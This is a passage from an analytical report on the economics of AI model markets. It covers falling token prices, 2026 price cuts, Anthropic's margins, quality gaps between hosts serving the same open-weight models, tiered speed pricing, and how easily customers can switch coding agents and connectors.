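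They are also careful about applying the results beyond OpenRouter. Its customers are mostly application developers who want to be able to switch, so they are the buyers most sensitive to price and quality. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data and probably switch models more slowly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT don't appear either, but their developers usually move everyone to the new model on release day, so old models may lose users even faster. Across 277 applications, models lost share mainly because individual applications replaced them, not because applications using older models became less popular, which supports the main result.

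### Why prices fall while the best models stay expensive

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) covers prices over a longer period. Its data include prices for 318 models on OpenRouter on one day in March 2026, Epoch AI's records on 3,237 models, and 62 prices collected by hand for well-known releases since 2020. Input tokens cost $60 per million for GPT-3 in 2020 and $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, a 600-fold fall. The price of a given level of quality fell further, since Gemini 2.0 Flash is a far better model than GPT-3.

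Du then sorted models by price. Prices halved every 1.1 years among models under 50 cents per million input tokens, and every 1.55 years in the middle group. Both declines are faster than Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, roughly halving the cost of computing. Du found no steady decline among flagship models, which cost more than $5 per million input tokens.

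Part of that result comes from sorting the models by price. A flagship whose price falls below $5 leaves the group, so the flagships that remain always look expensive. Du also classifies GPT-4 inconsistently, first listing it as a flagship and then using its $30 price as the start of the middle group's decline.

The study dates a turning point to May 2024. That month OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, down from $30 for GPT-4, and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. OpenAI followed in July with GPT-4o mini at $0.15. Du concludes that competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. The sequence of events makes this plausible, but the statistical test uses only 16 prices from before the break. It also selects the date with the strongest result and then treats it as if Du had chosen it in advance, which exaggerates the break's statistical significance.

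Du also found that doubling a model's training cost goes with a price about 35 per cent higher, and takes this as evidence that developers pass on part of the cost. The estimate comes from 18 models and shrinks by more than two thirds in a comparison that allows for differences between developers. Training is also a sunk cost once it is finished, so it gives a developer no reason to charge more. Expensive training probably goes with high prices because it tends to produce better models.

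Du estimates that more sellers now share the market. The standard measure of concentration adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares, giving 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,000 for five equal firms. It fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 per cent to 34. But Du had no sales data and estimated the shares indirectly. Zhang and colleagues, using revenue on OpenRouter, get a figure equivalent to 3,500 for the spring of 2026, about what three equal firms would produce. Newcomers may have gained a larger share of usage than of revenue.

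In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling 13-fold a year, which means it halves about every three months. Estimates vary widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls ranging from about threefold on one mathematics competition to a thousandfold elsewhere.

The price of last year's quality falls because newer models match it at a lower price, even if the developer of the best model keeps its price unchanged. On OpenRouter the price of a given quality fell by 71 per cent a year, but the average price customers paid per token fell by only 17 per cent, because they kept moving to better models. Developers of closed models changed a model's list price in fewer than one month in twenty.

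A model with a higher price per token can also do a job for less money. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models at the same score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To solve roughly 27 per cent of the problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more than three times as much per token, but the whole test cost a little over a third as much.

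Cheaper rivals can undercut the premium for a better model, as happened with reasoning models, which write out long calculations before answering. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1 in late 2024. Early the next year, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, at $0.55. Du argues that o1's price must have reflected market power, since nobody could sell reasoning at $0.55 if it inherently cost $15 to supply. But in the quarter after R1's release, OpenAI still charged $10 for o3, a newer model.

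### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI cut prices on 30 July 2026, three weeks after it launched the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80 per cent cut for Luna, the company's cheapest model, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and a 20 per cent cut for Terra, the middle model. The price of Sol, the flagship, stayed the same. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) extended the same cuts that day to customers who buy the models through Amazon.

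OpenAI attributed the cuts to greater efficiency. It said Sol had rewritten some of the software that runs the models, which helped cut serving costs by 20 per cent, and that Sol's experiments had made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient. Together those gains would save about 30 per cent, well short of 80 per cent. Other improvements that OpenAI did not quantify may explain the rest, or the company may have accepted a lower margin. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also cites pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models, which compete most directly with Luna.

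According to OpenAI, Luna performed about as well as the leading models of a year earlier at 6% of the cost per task. That is a 17-fold fall in cost in a year, in the same range as Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price.

OpenAI kept Sol's price unchanged only until it had a better model to sell. In September the company released GPT-6 Astra as its new flagship, and on the 22nd it launched GPT-6 Sol at half the price of the old Sol. GPT-6 Luna came out the same day at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. Judging by the size of the July cut, the first Luna cost about $1 and $6 at launch. An OpenAI spokesperson told Franzen that the new prices were permanent (*OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026).

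Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 90 minutes earlier, according to The News International's *OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (2026). Opus 5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet 5 cost the same as Sol, at an introductory price that Anthropic had made permanent in August. Franzen's comparison uses list prices, which exclude the private discounts that some large customers get.

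| Model | Developer | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | $2 | $6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4 | $20 |

Suppose a job takes 400,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens with any of these models. It costs 9 cents with Luna, $1.80 with Sol or Sonnet 5 and $3.60 with Opus 5.5. If success is worth $10, Opus has to succeed 18 percentage points more often than Sol to be worth the extra $1.80. If success is worth $100, a lead of 1.8 points is enough. Customers who value success differently can therefore sensibly pay very different prices, as Shaked and Sutton's theory predicts.

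Buyers will also pay for speed. In July OpenAI began offering a fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol that produces answers of the same quality up to two and a half times faster, at twice the price.

Price reductions have cost Anthropic an estimated $600 million in revenue, or about 3.5 per cent of its sales in the third quarter alone. The real loss is smaller if lower prices led customers to buy more tokens. The 3.5 per cent is small compared with Luna's 80 per cent, which suggests that Anthropic earns most of its money where buyers still pay for quality.

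### What Anthropic keeps

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure (Epoch AI's *Our latest work* rounds this to nearly $10 billion). That spending equaled 58% of revenue.

But this computing bill covers research and the training of future models as well as serving customers, so 42 per cent isn't Anthropic's gross margin. If serving customers took less than a third of the bill, as it did in the first half of the year, it cost less than $3.3 billion. That would leave more than 80 per cent of revenue before other costs of sales, such as cloud partners' fees. If Anthropic doubled its training budget but earned the same on each token, the 42 per cent would fall and its gross margin wouldn't change.

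The operating result is a better test of whether customers are paying for research, because it also deducts research, salaries and other running costs. Rijo gives the second- and third-quarter figures from Anthropic's amended prospectus, and the first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | −$1.7bn |
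| Second | $11.6bn | $1.0bn |
| Third | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn |

Over the nine months Anthropic lost about $1.3 billion on $33.2 billion of revenue. Without the third quarter's $2 billion non-cash donation charge, it would have made a small operating profit. Its customers therefore paid for almost all of its spending, including research on models they could not yet use, so the price of a token must have covered more than the machine time.

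The result may make the underlying business look better than it is, for two reasons. Revenue was twelve times as high as a year earlier, so Anthropic was selling to a much larger market than the one for which it had trained its older models. Computing was also scarce, which can keep prices up even for identical models, so some of Anthropic's margin could disappear as new data centres open.

### Staying ahead with models that don't last

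These figures support the view that every model becomes a commodity. A developer can charge for its lead for a few months before rivals match it, and within a year a cheap model does the same work. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less. These open models limit what anyone can charge for a model as good as last year's best.

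A developer whose model loses the lead can regain it with its next model. Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, even though customers abandoned each of its models in turn. Its share ranged from a third to two thirds. Anthropic made eight of the 30 leading models in that period, and typically released each one a week after a rival's model.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how long a developer stays ahead after a release that clearly improves its position. Its lead over the average of the top five developers shrank by about a third in six months and by 60 per cent in a year, counting any further models it released. That is much slower than the decline of a single model, but the estimate is based on 47 releases and has a wide margin of error. By the study's formula, a developer with 27 per cent of the market that stopped releasing models would lose nearly seven-eighths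 of its share in a year.

Staying ahead is worthwhile only if each new model earns more than it costs. In the bug-fixing example, a developer that regains its ten-point lead every three months earns $500 million a year from the premium, so it can afford to spend only $125 million on each model. If the market grows tenfold, each three-month lead is worth $1.25 billion, and a $1 billion model pays for itself. But the larger market also gives rivals a reason to spend more and catch up sooner.

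The lead also has to matter to customers. Once one model fixes 98 per cent of the bugs and another fixes 96, the better one is worth only 40 cents more per million tokens, and its developer needs harder tasks on which to sell it. But on a $200 job that takes 5 million tokens, a model that succeeds half the time is worth $12 more per million than one that succeeds a fifth of the time. Gaps that large still exist, for example between Opus 5.5 and Ergo on the longest tasks in Amazon's own tests.

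## What can a host sell when rivals run the same model?

A company that hosts open-weight models can't charge extra for a better model, because its rivals can download the same weights. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 29 hosts on a Chinese routing service in late 2025, and 24 of them offered at least one of DeepSeek's models. The large cloud firms sell open-weight models too. Customers can switch hosts with little change to their code. Sacra's *API commoditization and hyperscaler consolidation* concludes that the basic service "still behaves like a price board".

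### How the same weights become different services

To produce a token, a processor has to read the model's weights from memory. Llama 3.3 70B, a widely hosted model from Meta, has 70 billion weights. In their original form they take up 140 gigabytes, too much for one Nvidia H100 processor, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Hosts can compress the model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which is called quantization. At half its original size, the model fits on one H100, which can read all of it in about 20 milliseconds. Compression makes each token cheaper to produce and usually does little harm, but it can make the answers worse if done carelessly.

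Once the processor has read the weights, it can use them for many customers at the same time. This is called batching, and it lowers the cost of each token but makes every customer wait longer. Hosts can also store the results of processing text that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions, and reuse them. A host with few spare machines saves money, but requests queue when demand is high. Hosts also differ in where their data centres are and in how long they keep customers' text.

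Li and colleagues found that most list prices for popular models were within 5 per cent of the developer's own price, but the service varied much more. Some hosts handled over a million requests and were slow on fewer than 0.3 per cent of them, while others with less traffic were slow on nearly 5 per cent. The researchers didn't publish their definition of slow. Some hosts accepted less text per request, which rules them out for long documents. Some reported a failed request as a success and returned an empty answer, so the customer's software could not detect the failure.

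In one study, sending requests for DeepSeek-V3.2 to whichever host was performing well raised average output speed by about 90 per cent compared with sending them directly to DeepSeek. Several of the researchers work for the company that provides the routing service, so they have an interest in this result. They also didn't check whether the faster hosts' answers were as good.

### Forty points apart on the same test

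He, Wen and colleagues (2026) checked hosts' answers in *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*. They bought access to six open-weight models through a public marketplace, sent each request to a named host and blocked the marketplace from rerouting it. They recorded each host's accuracy, cost, response time and share of requests answered, then repeated the measurements 13 and 43 days later. The main accuracy tests used 100 or 150 questions per host.

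The largest price gap was between two hosts of Llama 3.3 70B. Cloudflare charged six times as much as DeepInfra, the cheapest host.

| Test | DeepInfra, $0.21 per million tokens | Cloudflare, $1.27 per million tokens | Range across all hosts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96% | 56% | 56–96% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 81% | 78% | 78–84% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 84% | 63% | 63–84% |

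A customer who tested Cloudflare's version only on general knowledge would have noticed little wrong. The researchers could not tell whether compression, a software fault or the marketplace caused the problem. In an early run, they made a good model look bad by cutting its answers off too soon, but they fixed this before the reported tests.

Failures this bad were rare. In 15 of 17 combinations of model and test, the best and worst hosts were within 11 points of each other. In 10 of those, they were within 4 points, a gap that chance could easily produce with so few questions. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) found differences of up to 12.5 points in mathematics and programming across 78 services. Most hosts therefore seem to deliver the model they advertise, but customers who don't test a host before choosing it take some risk.

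Paying more doesn't remove the risk. He and colleagues ranked hosts by price and by performance in 21 combinations of model and test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The median correlation was 0.05 between price and accuracy, and zero between price and availability. The median for price and response time was −0.61, and the correlation was negative in all 21 cases, so customers who paid more tended to get faster answers.

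Suppose a customer picks the cheapest host that answers reliably and scores within five points of the best. In the nine smaller tests where accuracy differed between hosts, this saved a median of 50 per cent compared with the most expensive host. But on the slowest requests, the cheapest host typically took 7.8 times as long as the fastest host that met the same standard, which cost nearly twice as much.

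Google was among the more expensive hosts of Llama 4 Maverick. It charged $0.75 per million tokens, while DigitalOcean, a much smaller cloud company, charged $0.45. Google's version scored 95 per cent in mathematics against DigitalOcean's 96, and 77 per cent in general knowledge against 83. Chance could explain both gaps, but the scores don't justify paying two-thirds more. Google's customers may be paying for the convenience of a supplier they already use.

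The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem with used cars in 1970. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, and honest sellers have less reason to offer it. A host can save money by compressing a model carelessly, and a careful host gets no reward unless customers test the answers. Even then, the careful host can only match the original model, so it can hardly charge a premium for accuracy, though it could lose customers if its accuracy fell.

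Customers also have to keep testing hosts. After 13 days, the best choice of host had changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases, mostly because a host became available again or began limiting requests, and once because accuracy had dropped. He and colleagues built a router that tests a cheap host before sending it any customer's work. In a 36-hour trial on Llama 3.3 70B, it moved from a host charging $1.04 to one charging $0.21, which cut the total cost, including testing, by 57 per cent. The whole trial used less than eight cents' worth of tokens, so it shows that the method can work but is only weak evidence of savings at scale.

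### Fast tokens and cheap tokens

In these measurements, speed was the only thing customers reliably got by paying more. A host can sell it by processing fewer customers' requests in each batch.

Suppose a processor costs $2.29 an hour and, for each new token, needs 20 milliseconds to read the weights plus half a millisecond for each customer in the batch. The table leaves out the time needed to read prompts.

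| Customers in the batch | Tokens per second for each customer | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | $13.04 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | $1.59 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | $0.64 |
| 100 | 14 | 1,429 | $0.45 |

Going from 10 customers to 40 cuts the cost by 60 per cent, but it also cuts each customer's speed by 38 per cent. A company summarising documents overnight would accept the slower speed, but one running a voice assistant might not.

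A host can earn more by selling both fast and slow services. Suppose 100 customers each want a million tokens. Half are in a hurry and would pay $5 for the fast service (10 to a batch) but only $2 for the slow one (40 to a batch). The other half would pay $2 for either. If the host sells only the slow service at $2, everybody buys and its profit is $136. If it sells only the fast service at $5, half the customers buy and its profit is about $171. If it offers both, each group chooses the service meant for it and the profit is about $239, 40 per cent more than from the best single offer.

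In *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026) model customers who differ in how much they will pay, how much work they have and how much they dislike waiting. They prove that if faster hardware helps impatient customers more than patient ones, a seller can set prices at which each group picks the right tier, without knowing which customers are impatient. That condition held in 83 per cent of 105 simulated settings, which used speeds for a 70-billion-weight Llama model on Nvidia's H100 and its newer, faster B200.

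In the main example, offering both processors earned 26 to 66 per cent more profit than offering only the better one, as long as customers could wait at least 30 seconds. When they could wait only 10 seconds, a single tier was more profitable. A second tier added almost no profit when customers valued each request ten times as much, because nearly everyone was worth serving on the fast machine.

These profits assume a monopoly. In the example with 100 customers, a rival with the same processors could undercut both offers until fast tokens cost $1.59 and slow ones $0.64. Customers would still have a choice of speeds, but neither host would profit from providing it. Developers of new models have more freedom. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot launched the model in October alongside a version that was two to three times as fast and cost twice as much. Moonshot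 had promised to publish the weights by 4 November, so other hosts couldn't copy the offer for up to 12 days.

Groq and Cerebras tried to offer speeds that other hosts couldn't match. Both designed chips that keep a model's weights in on-chip memory, where the processor can read them much more quickly. This memory takes up a lot of space, so Groq had to spread a large model over hundreds of chips. He and colleagues found that Groq was the fastest host in all six combinations that included it.

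In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology in a deal reported at $20 billion and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross. The next month Cerebras signed a contract worth more than $10 billion to supply OpenAI with computing. Special chips set both companies apart, but their largest deals were with a chipmaker and a model developer. Neither deal shows that selling tokens from open-weight models to the public is a good business, even for the fastest host.

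### What automatic routing leaves for the cheapest host

A customer who lets software choose has no loyalty to any host. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) describes an extreme case, a marketplace where hosts bid for each request. The marketplace gives nearly all of the work to the lowest bidder whose answers are good enough, and pays that host roughly the next-lowest acceptable bid.

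Suppose a customer requires 90 per cent accuracy and four hosts bid.

| Host | Cost per million tokens | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.30 | 60% | fails the test |
| B | $0.40 | 92% | wins, is paid $0.50 and keeps $0.10 |
| C | $0.50 | 93% | gets almost no work |
| D | $0.90 | 95% | gets almost no work |

Host B has no reason to bid above its cost. A bid of $0.45 would still earn it $0.50, while a bid of $0.55 would lose the work to C. Bidding below cost is no better, because B might win at a price that doesn't cover its expenses. With honest bids, the winner's profit on each unit is

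*c*₂ − *c*₁

where *c*₁ is its own cost and *c*₂ is the cost of the next-cheapest host that passes the test. On 10 trillion tokens a year, B makes $1 million. If C finds a way to serve the model for $0.41, B's profit falls to $100,000, even though B's own service hasn't changed. Host D's higher accuracy earns nothing, because the customer asked only for 90 per cent.

The real design is more complicated because the marketplace must learn how good each host is, and the hosts must learn what the work costs them. The marketplace sends some requests to other hosts to find out, and the researchers prove that the share of such requests shrinks towards zero as the total number of requests grows. They tested the design with simulated hosts running different Llama and Qwen models, assuming that each host's cost was its list price divided by 1.25.

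On science questions, where two acceptable hosts had similar costs, the customer paid 10 per cent less than the best list price by the end, including the cost of trying other hosts. On school mathematics, the next-cheapest acceptable host was much more expensive than the winner, and the customer paid 51 per cent more than the list price. Automatic bidding therefore doesn't always lower prices. Hosts running the same model on similar machines should be closer to the science case, leaving the winner a very small margin.

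The design suits only large amounts of similar work that software can grade. In the simulations, it took about 10,000 to 30,000 requests before the best host received the largest share. Today's marketplaces mostly use posted prices, which means hosts can earn more profit from customers who don't compare hosts.

### How open weights limit the price of closed models

Hosts also limit what developers who never publish their weights can charge. In the earlier bug-fixing example, if hosts sell a model that succeeds 70 per cent of the time for the $2 per million tokens it costs to serve, the developer of a model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time can't charge more than $4. If a new open-weight model succeeds 78 per cent of the time and costs the same to serve, that limit falls to $2.40.

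The limit applies even if hardly anyone buys the open-weight model. A closed developer can keep 95 per cent of the market at $2.40, but it will lose customers if it goes back to $4. Patience also says that open-weight models can set prices without winning market share. A small share is poor evidence that they don't matter. Customers can credibly threaten to switch because several hosts sell the same model.

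The limit depends on how soon open-weight models catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each major open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

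| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the lag on a customer's own work may be longer than three months.

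The lag also depends on which models a customer will accept. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December. A bank that refuses Chinese models has a weaker alternative to Claude or GPT than a start-up that will use Kimi, so closed developers can charge the bank more. According to Willison, Moonshot priced Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, which leaves Anthropic some room on price even with customers who would consider Kimi.

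Competition from open-weight models doesn't limit the price of work those models can't do. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, argues that many people still pay for the most capable model because closed developers keep making new tasks possible, and that the price of a task drops sharply once an open-weight model can do it. This fits OpenAI's July 2026 price cuts, which were largest for its cheapest model and left the price of its flagship unchanged.

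### What hosts earn

The leading hosts are private companies and publish little about their margins. In *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, Tunguz (2026) estimates that a host pays $9 a year for each watt of computing power it rents and charges customers $15 for what that watt produces. That is a gross margin of 40 per cent, compared with 65 to 85 per cent for Anthropic, depending on how its prospectus is read. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, modelled one kind of machine running one large AI model, so the estimate is more a guide to how the business works than a measurement of any host's profit.

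The estimate assumes customers pay for 65 per cent of the machine's capacity. At the same token prices, the host would break even at 39 per cent. The rent matters just as much. Tunguz quotes the chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out AI processors, as saying new contracts of four or five years cost $20 to $25 per watt. A host paying $20 would lose $5 a year on every watt at today's token prices, and would have to more than double those prices to get its 40 per cent margin back.

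Selling dedicated capacity protects a host from the cost of idle machines. The customer reserves processors and pays for them whether it uses them or not, and in return it doesn't have to queue behind others. This suits companies with steady work, because each token costs more when the processors are often idle. In the table of batch sizes, a processor that serves 40 customers at once produces a million tokens for $0.64 when it is always busy, but for $2.54 when it is busy only a quarter of the time.

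Fireworks has gone furthest towards selling models that its rivals don't run. More than 95 per cent of the 40 trillion tokens it serves each day come from custom work, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026). Fireworks' customers include Uber, Shopify and Notion. A company can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own examples and pay Fireworks to run the result. No other host lists that exact model for sale, although the company can often take the weights elsewhere.

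Fireworks, which is betting that companies will build specialised models instead of renting general ones, raised $1.5 billion in July at a valuation of $17.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Fireworks raises $1.5bn to build specialized intelligence*). By October it was seeking a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion. In July its revenue was running at about $1 billion a year, or around 7 cents per million tokens. That is slightly less than the 8.4-cent average for open-weight models on OpenRouter, so custom work seems to bring Fireworks a lot of business without a high price per token. The comparison is rough, because the mix of models and of input and output tokens may differ considerably.

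Together AI is moving in a similar direction. Its *Polymorphic Inference* lists reserved capacity with service guarantees, dedicated machines, processor clusters for rent and further training of models. Deutscher (2026), in *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud*, describes the company as a cloud. DeepInfra has added private installations and multi-year computing contracts, according to Sacra. These hosts are avoiding direct price comparison by becoming more like the large cloud firms, which have rented out machines for much longer.

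Hosts also have to convince customers that customers' data are safe. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) disclosed a leak of some prompts customers sent to its shared service in June and July. Nexithon Technologies reports that an intruder used Fireworks' internal credentials to reach settings in a limited number of customers' test jobs. Such incidents give a cautious company a reason to pay more for dedicated machines, or to buy from a large cloud firm that its security team has already approved.

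### Hosting under local law

Some customers want a supplier that a foreign government can't give orders to. An American cloud firm can't solve this problem for European customers by cutting its price, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that the firm controls, even if it stores the data in Europe. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that the company could not rule out handing over French citizens' data without French approval.

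The French developer Mistral has built much of its business around such customers. It publishes the weights of many of its models and lets customers run them on their own machines. France's armed forces ministry has signed an agreement to use Mistral's models. In June 2025 Mistral also announced a computing service, starting with 18,000 Nvidia processors in a data centre south of Paris, so that customers could have the model, the machines and the supplier in Europe.

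The demand is real but still small compared with the market for the best models. By February 2026 Mistral's annualized revenue was over $400 million, about twenty times as much as a year earlier, but roughly 2 per cent of Anthropic's in the same quarter. Some of Mistral's customers surely chose it for its prices or for help from its engineers. A customer that insists on a European supplier may also have to accept a weaker model.

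Local control distinguishes Mistral more from Amazon than from other European companies. The French cloud firms OVHcloud and Scaleway can download the same open weights, including Mistral's own, and host them under the same laws. Amazon has responded by opening a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026 with its own local management. That cloud still has an American parent, so the most cautious governments may not accept it, but a company that only needs its data to stay in Europe probably will.

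## Do products built on a model make it harder to replace?

A developer that sells only API access to its model leaves customers to build most of the product. They write the prompts, connect the model to their data and design the interface. OpenAI and Anthropic now sell finished tools as well. One reason is the extra revenue. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites the Princeton lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, who argued that if models earn only a commodity's margin, developers need revenue from applications to pay for their data centres. The other reason is that people learn a tool and arrange their work around it, which could make it harder to replace than an API.

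### Coding agents

Coding agents are the best test so far. A programmer describes a change in ordinary language. The agent's software, called the harness, sends the description to the model with a list of tools for tasks such as reading a file, editing it or running a test. The model selects a tool, the harness runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the tests pass or the agent stops without succeeding. One request can take dozens of calls to the model, so coding agents use far more tokens than chatbots. Individuals usually pay a flat subscription of about $20 to $200 a month.

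Microsoft had a long head start in AI coding tools. Its subsidiary GitHub started selling Copilot to the public in June 2022, when it mainly suggested the next few lines of code. Cursor, a code editor that ran largely on Anthropic's models, followed in 2023. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025 and opened it to everyone in May. OpenAI released the first version of its Codex agent in April, and Google released a similar tool in June.

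By February 2026 Claude Code was earning $2.5 billion a year of Anthropic's $14 billion, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO*. In March, Brookings cited an estimate that Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot together held more than 70 per cent of the market, in roughly equal shares. Claude Code later passed both rivals in revenue, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*.

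AI Tool Briefing also relays reports from the spring that Claude Code brought in 50 to 60 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. At the $47 billion annual rate that Anthropic reached in May, that share would be at least $23.5 billion. Claude Code's revenue would then be more than nine times its February figure, while the rest of the company's sales would have no more than doubled. The reported share may include revenue from tokens that customers bought for other coding tools.

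GitHub lost its lead of almost three years, even with Microsoft's sales force behind it. Claude Code's lead looks fragile too. Rippling's engineers did most of their coding work with Anthropic's models in May 2026 but with OpenAI's by October. Rippling is only one company, but its engineers switched even though they were familiar with Anthropic's models. A head start in coding agents has brought in billions of dollars, but it hasn't stopped customers from leaving for something better or cheaper.

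### What a customer would have to rebuild

A coding agent is easy to replace because its work ends up in the customer's own files. Claude Code reads a project's standing instructions from a text file called CLAUDE.md, and Codex reads them from AGENTS.md, so a company can start switching by renaming that file.

Other products keep more on the provider's side. An office assistant drafts documents and answers questions about a company's files. A managed agent runs on the provider's machines, sometimes for hours, and the provider stores its progress, its permissions and a record of what it did. An assistant with memory keeps notes about a user between conversations. Connectors let a model look things up in a company's systems.

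| Product | What the customer can take along | What it loses or has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Code, tests and written instructions | Engineers' familiarity with the tool, and scripts that call it |
| Office assistant | Documents and emails | Staff training, shared chats and saved templates |
| Managed agent | The written description of the job | Stored progress, permissions, schedules and much of the testing |
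| Memory | Notes it can export as text | Whatever the old assistant used but didn't export |
| Connectors | Any that follow an open standard | Sign-in permissions and the security review |

A chatbot's stored memories lock users in less than they seem to, because users can move them. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a way to import memories from other chatbots. The user pastes a prepared prompt into the old chatbot, which lists what it has stored. The user then pastes that list into Claude.

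The main open standard for connectors is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. A company puts a small program called an MCP server in front of, say, its customer database. When an assistant connects, the server sends a list of available operations with a description of each. The model chooses one, the assistant sends the request, and the server returns the data.

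Connecting five assistants to 20 company systems takes 100 connectors without a shared standard, but only 20 servers with one such as MCP, because every assistant that supports the standard can use the same servers. A company that built its 20 servers for Claude can therefore add ChatGPT without building any more. OpenAI and Google both adopted MCP within five months of its release. Anthropic made it easier for customers to switch away from Claude but also easier to switch to it, which worked in its favor because it then had far fewer users than OpenAI.

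MCP covers only the connection. A new model may search the same database less skilfully, and the standard doesn't transfer a managed agent's progress or permissions. Managed agents are therefore the product most likely to make switching hard for customers. OpenAI began offering them in February 2026 with Frontier, a platform for building, running and supervising agents. Buyers seem aware of the risk. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reports that several Fortune 500 executives said they didn't want to pick just one model yet.

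### Half a dozen equal models

Benedict Evans argued in 2025 that AI developers had no defence except access to capital. In *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), he counted about half a dozen organisations with frontier models of roughly equal ability, overtaking one another every few weeks. He knew of no mechanism that would let one of them build a lead the others could never match.

Evans looked for a network effect, which makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Developers wrote programs for Windows because it had most of the users, and people bought Windows because it had most of the programs. Even a well-funded competitor with an equally good operating system couldn't break in. ChatGPT doesn't work like this, because its answers to one person don't improve when others sign up, and people who use an app built on a model usually don't know or care which model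 it is.

Evans also distinguishes network effects from stickiness. Memory makes an assistant sticky because it gives existing users a reason to stay, but it doesn't attract new ones. Even ChatGPT's stickiness was weak. Only 5 per cent of its 800 million to 900 million weekly users paid, and 80 per cent had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or less than three a day, which gave it little to learn from.

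If products are hard to tell apart, Evans expects brand and distribution to decide who wins, as when Microsoft used Windows to overtake Netscape in web browsers. Evans also doubts that OpenAI could lock in developers by controlling the standards through which apps connect to ChatGPT. A developer could support both OpenAI's standard and Google's with less work than writing separate iPhone and Android apps, and AI could write much of the code.

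The usage figures describe consumers, most of whom pay nothing, and a programmer who works with an agent all day is a very different customer. Evans also dismissed Anthropic as having almost no consumer awareness, yet by June its annualised revenue was nearly $50 billion, more than OpenAI's, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's rise is still good evidence for the main argument, because OpenAI's early lead and larger audience didn't prevent it. But a temporary lead can still be profitable, and Evans's essay is more convincing about whether a lead will last than about whether it will be profitable.

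### Advantages that might grow by themselves

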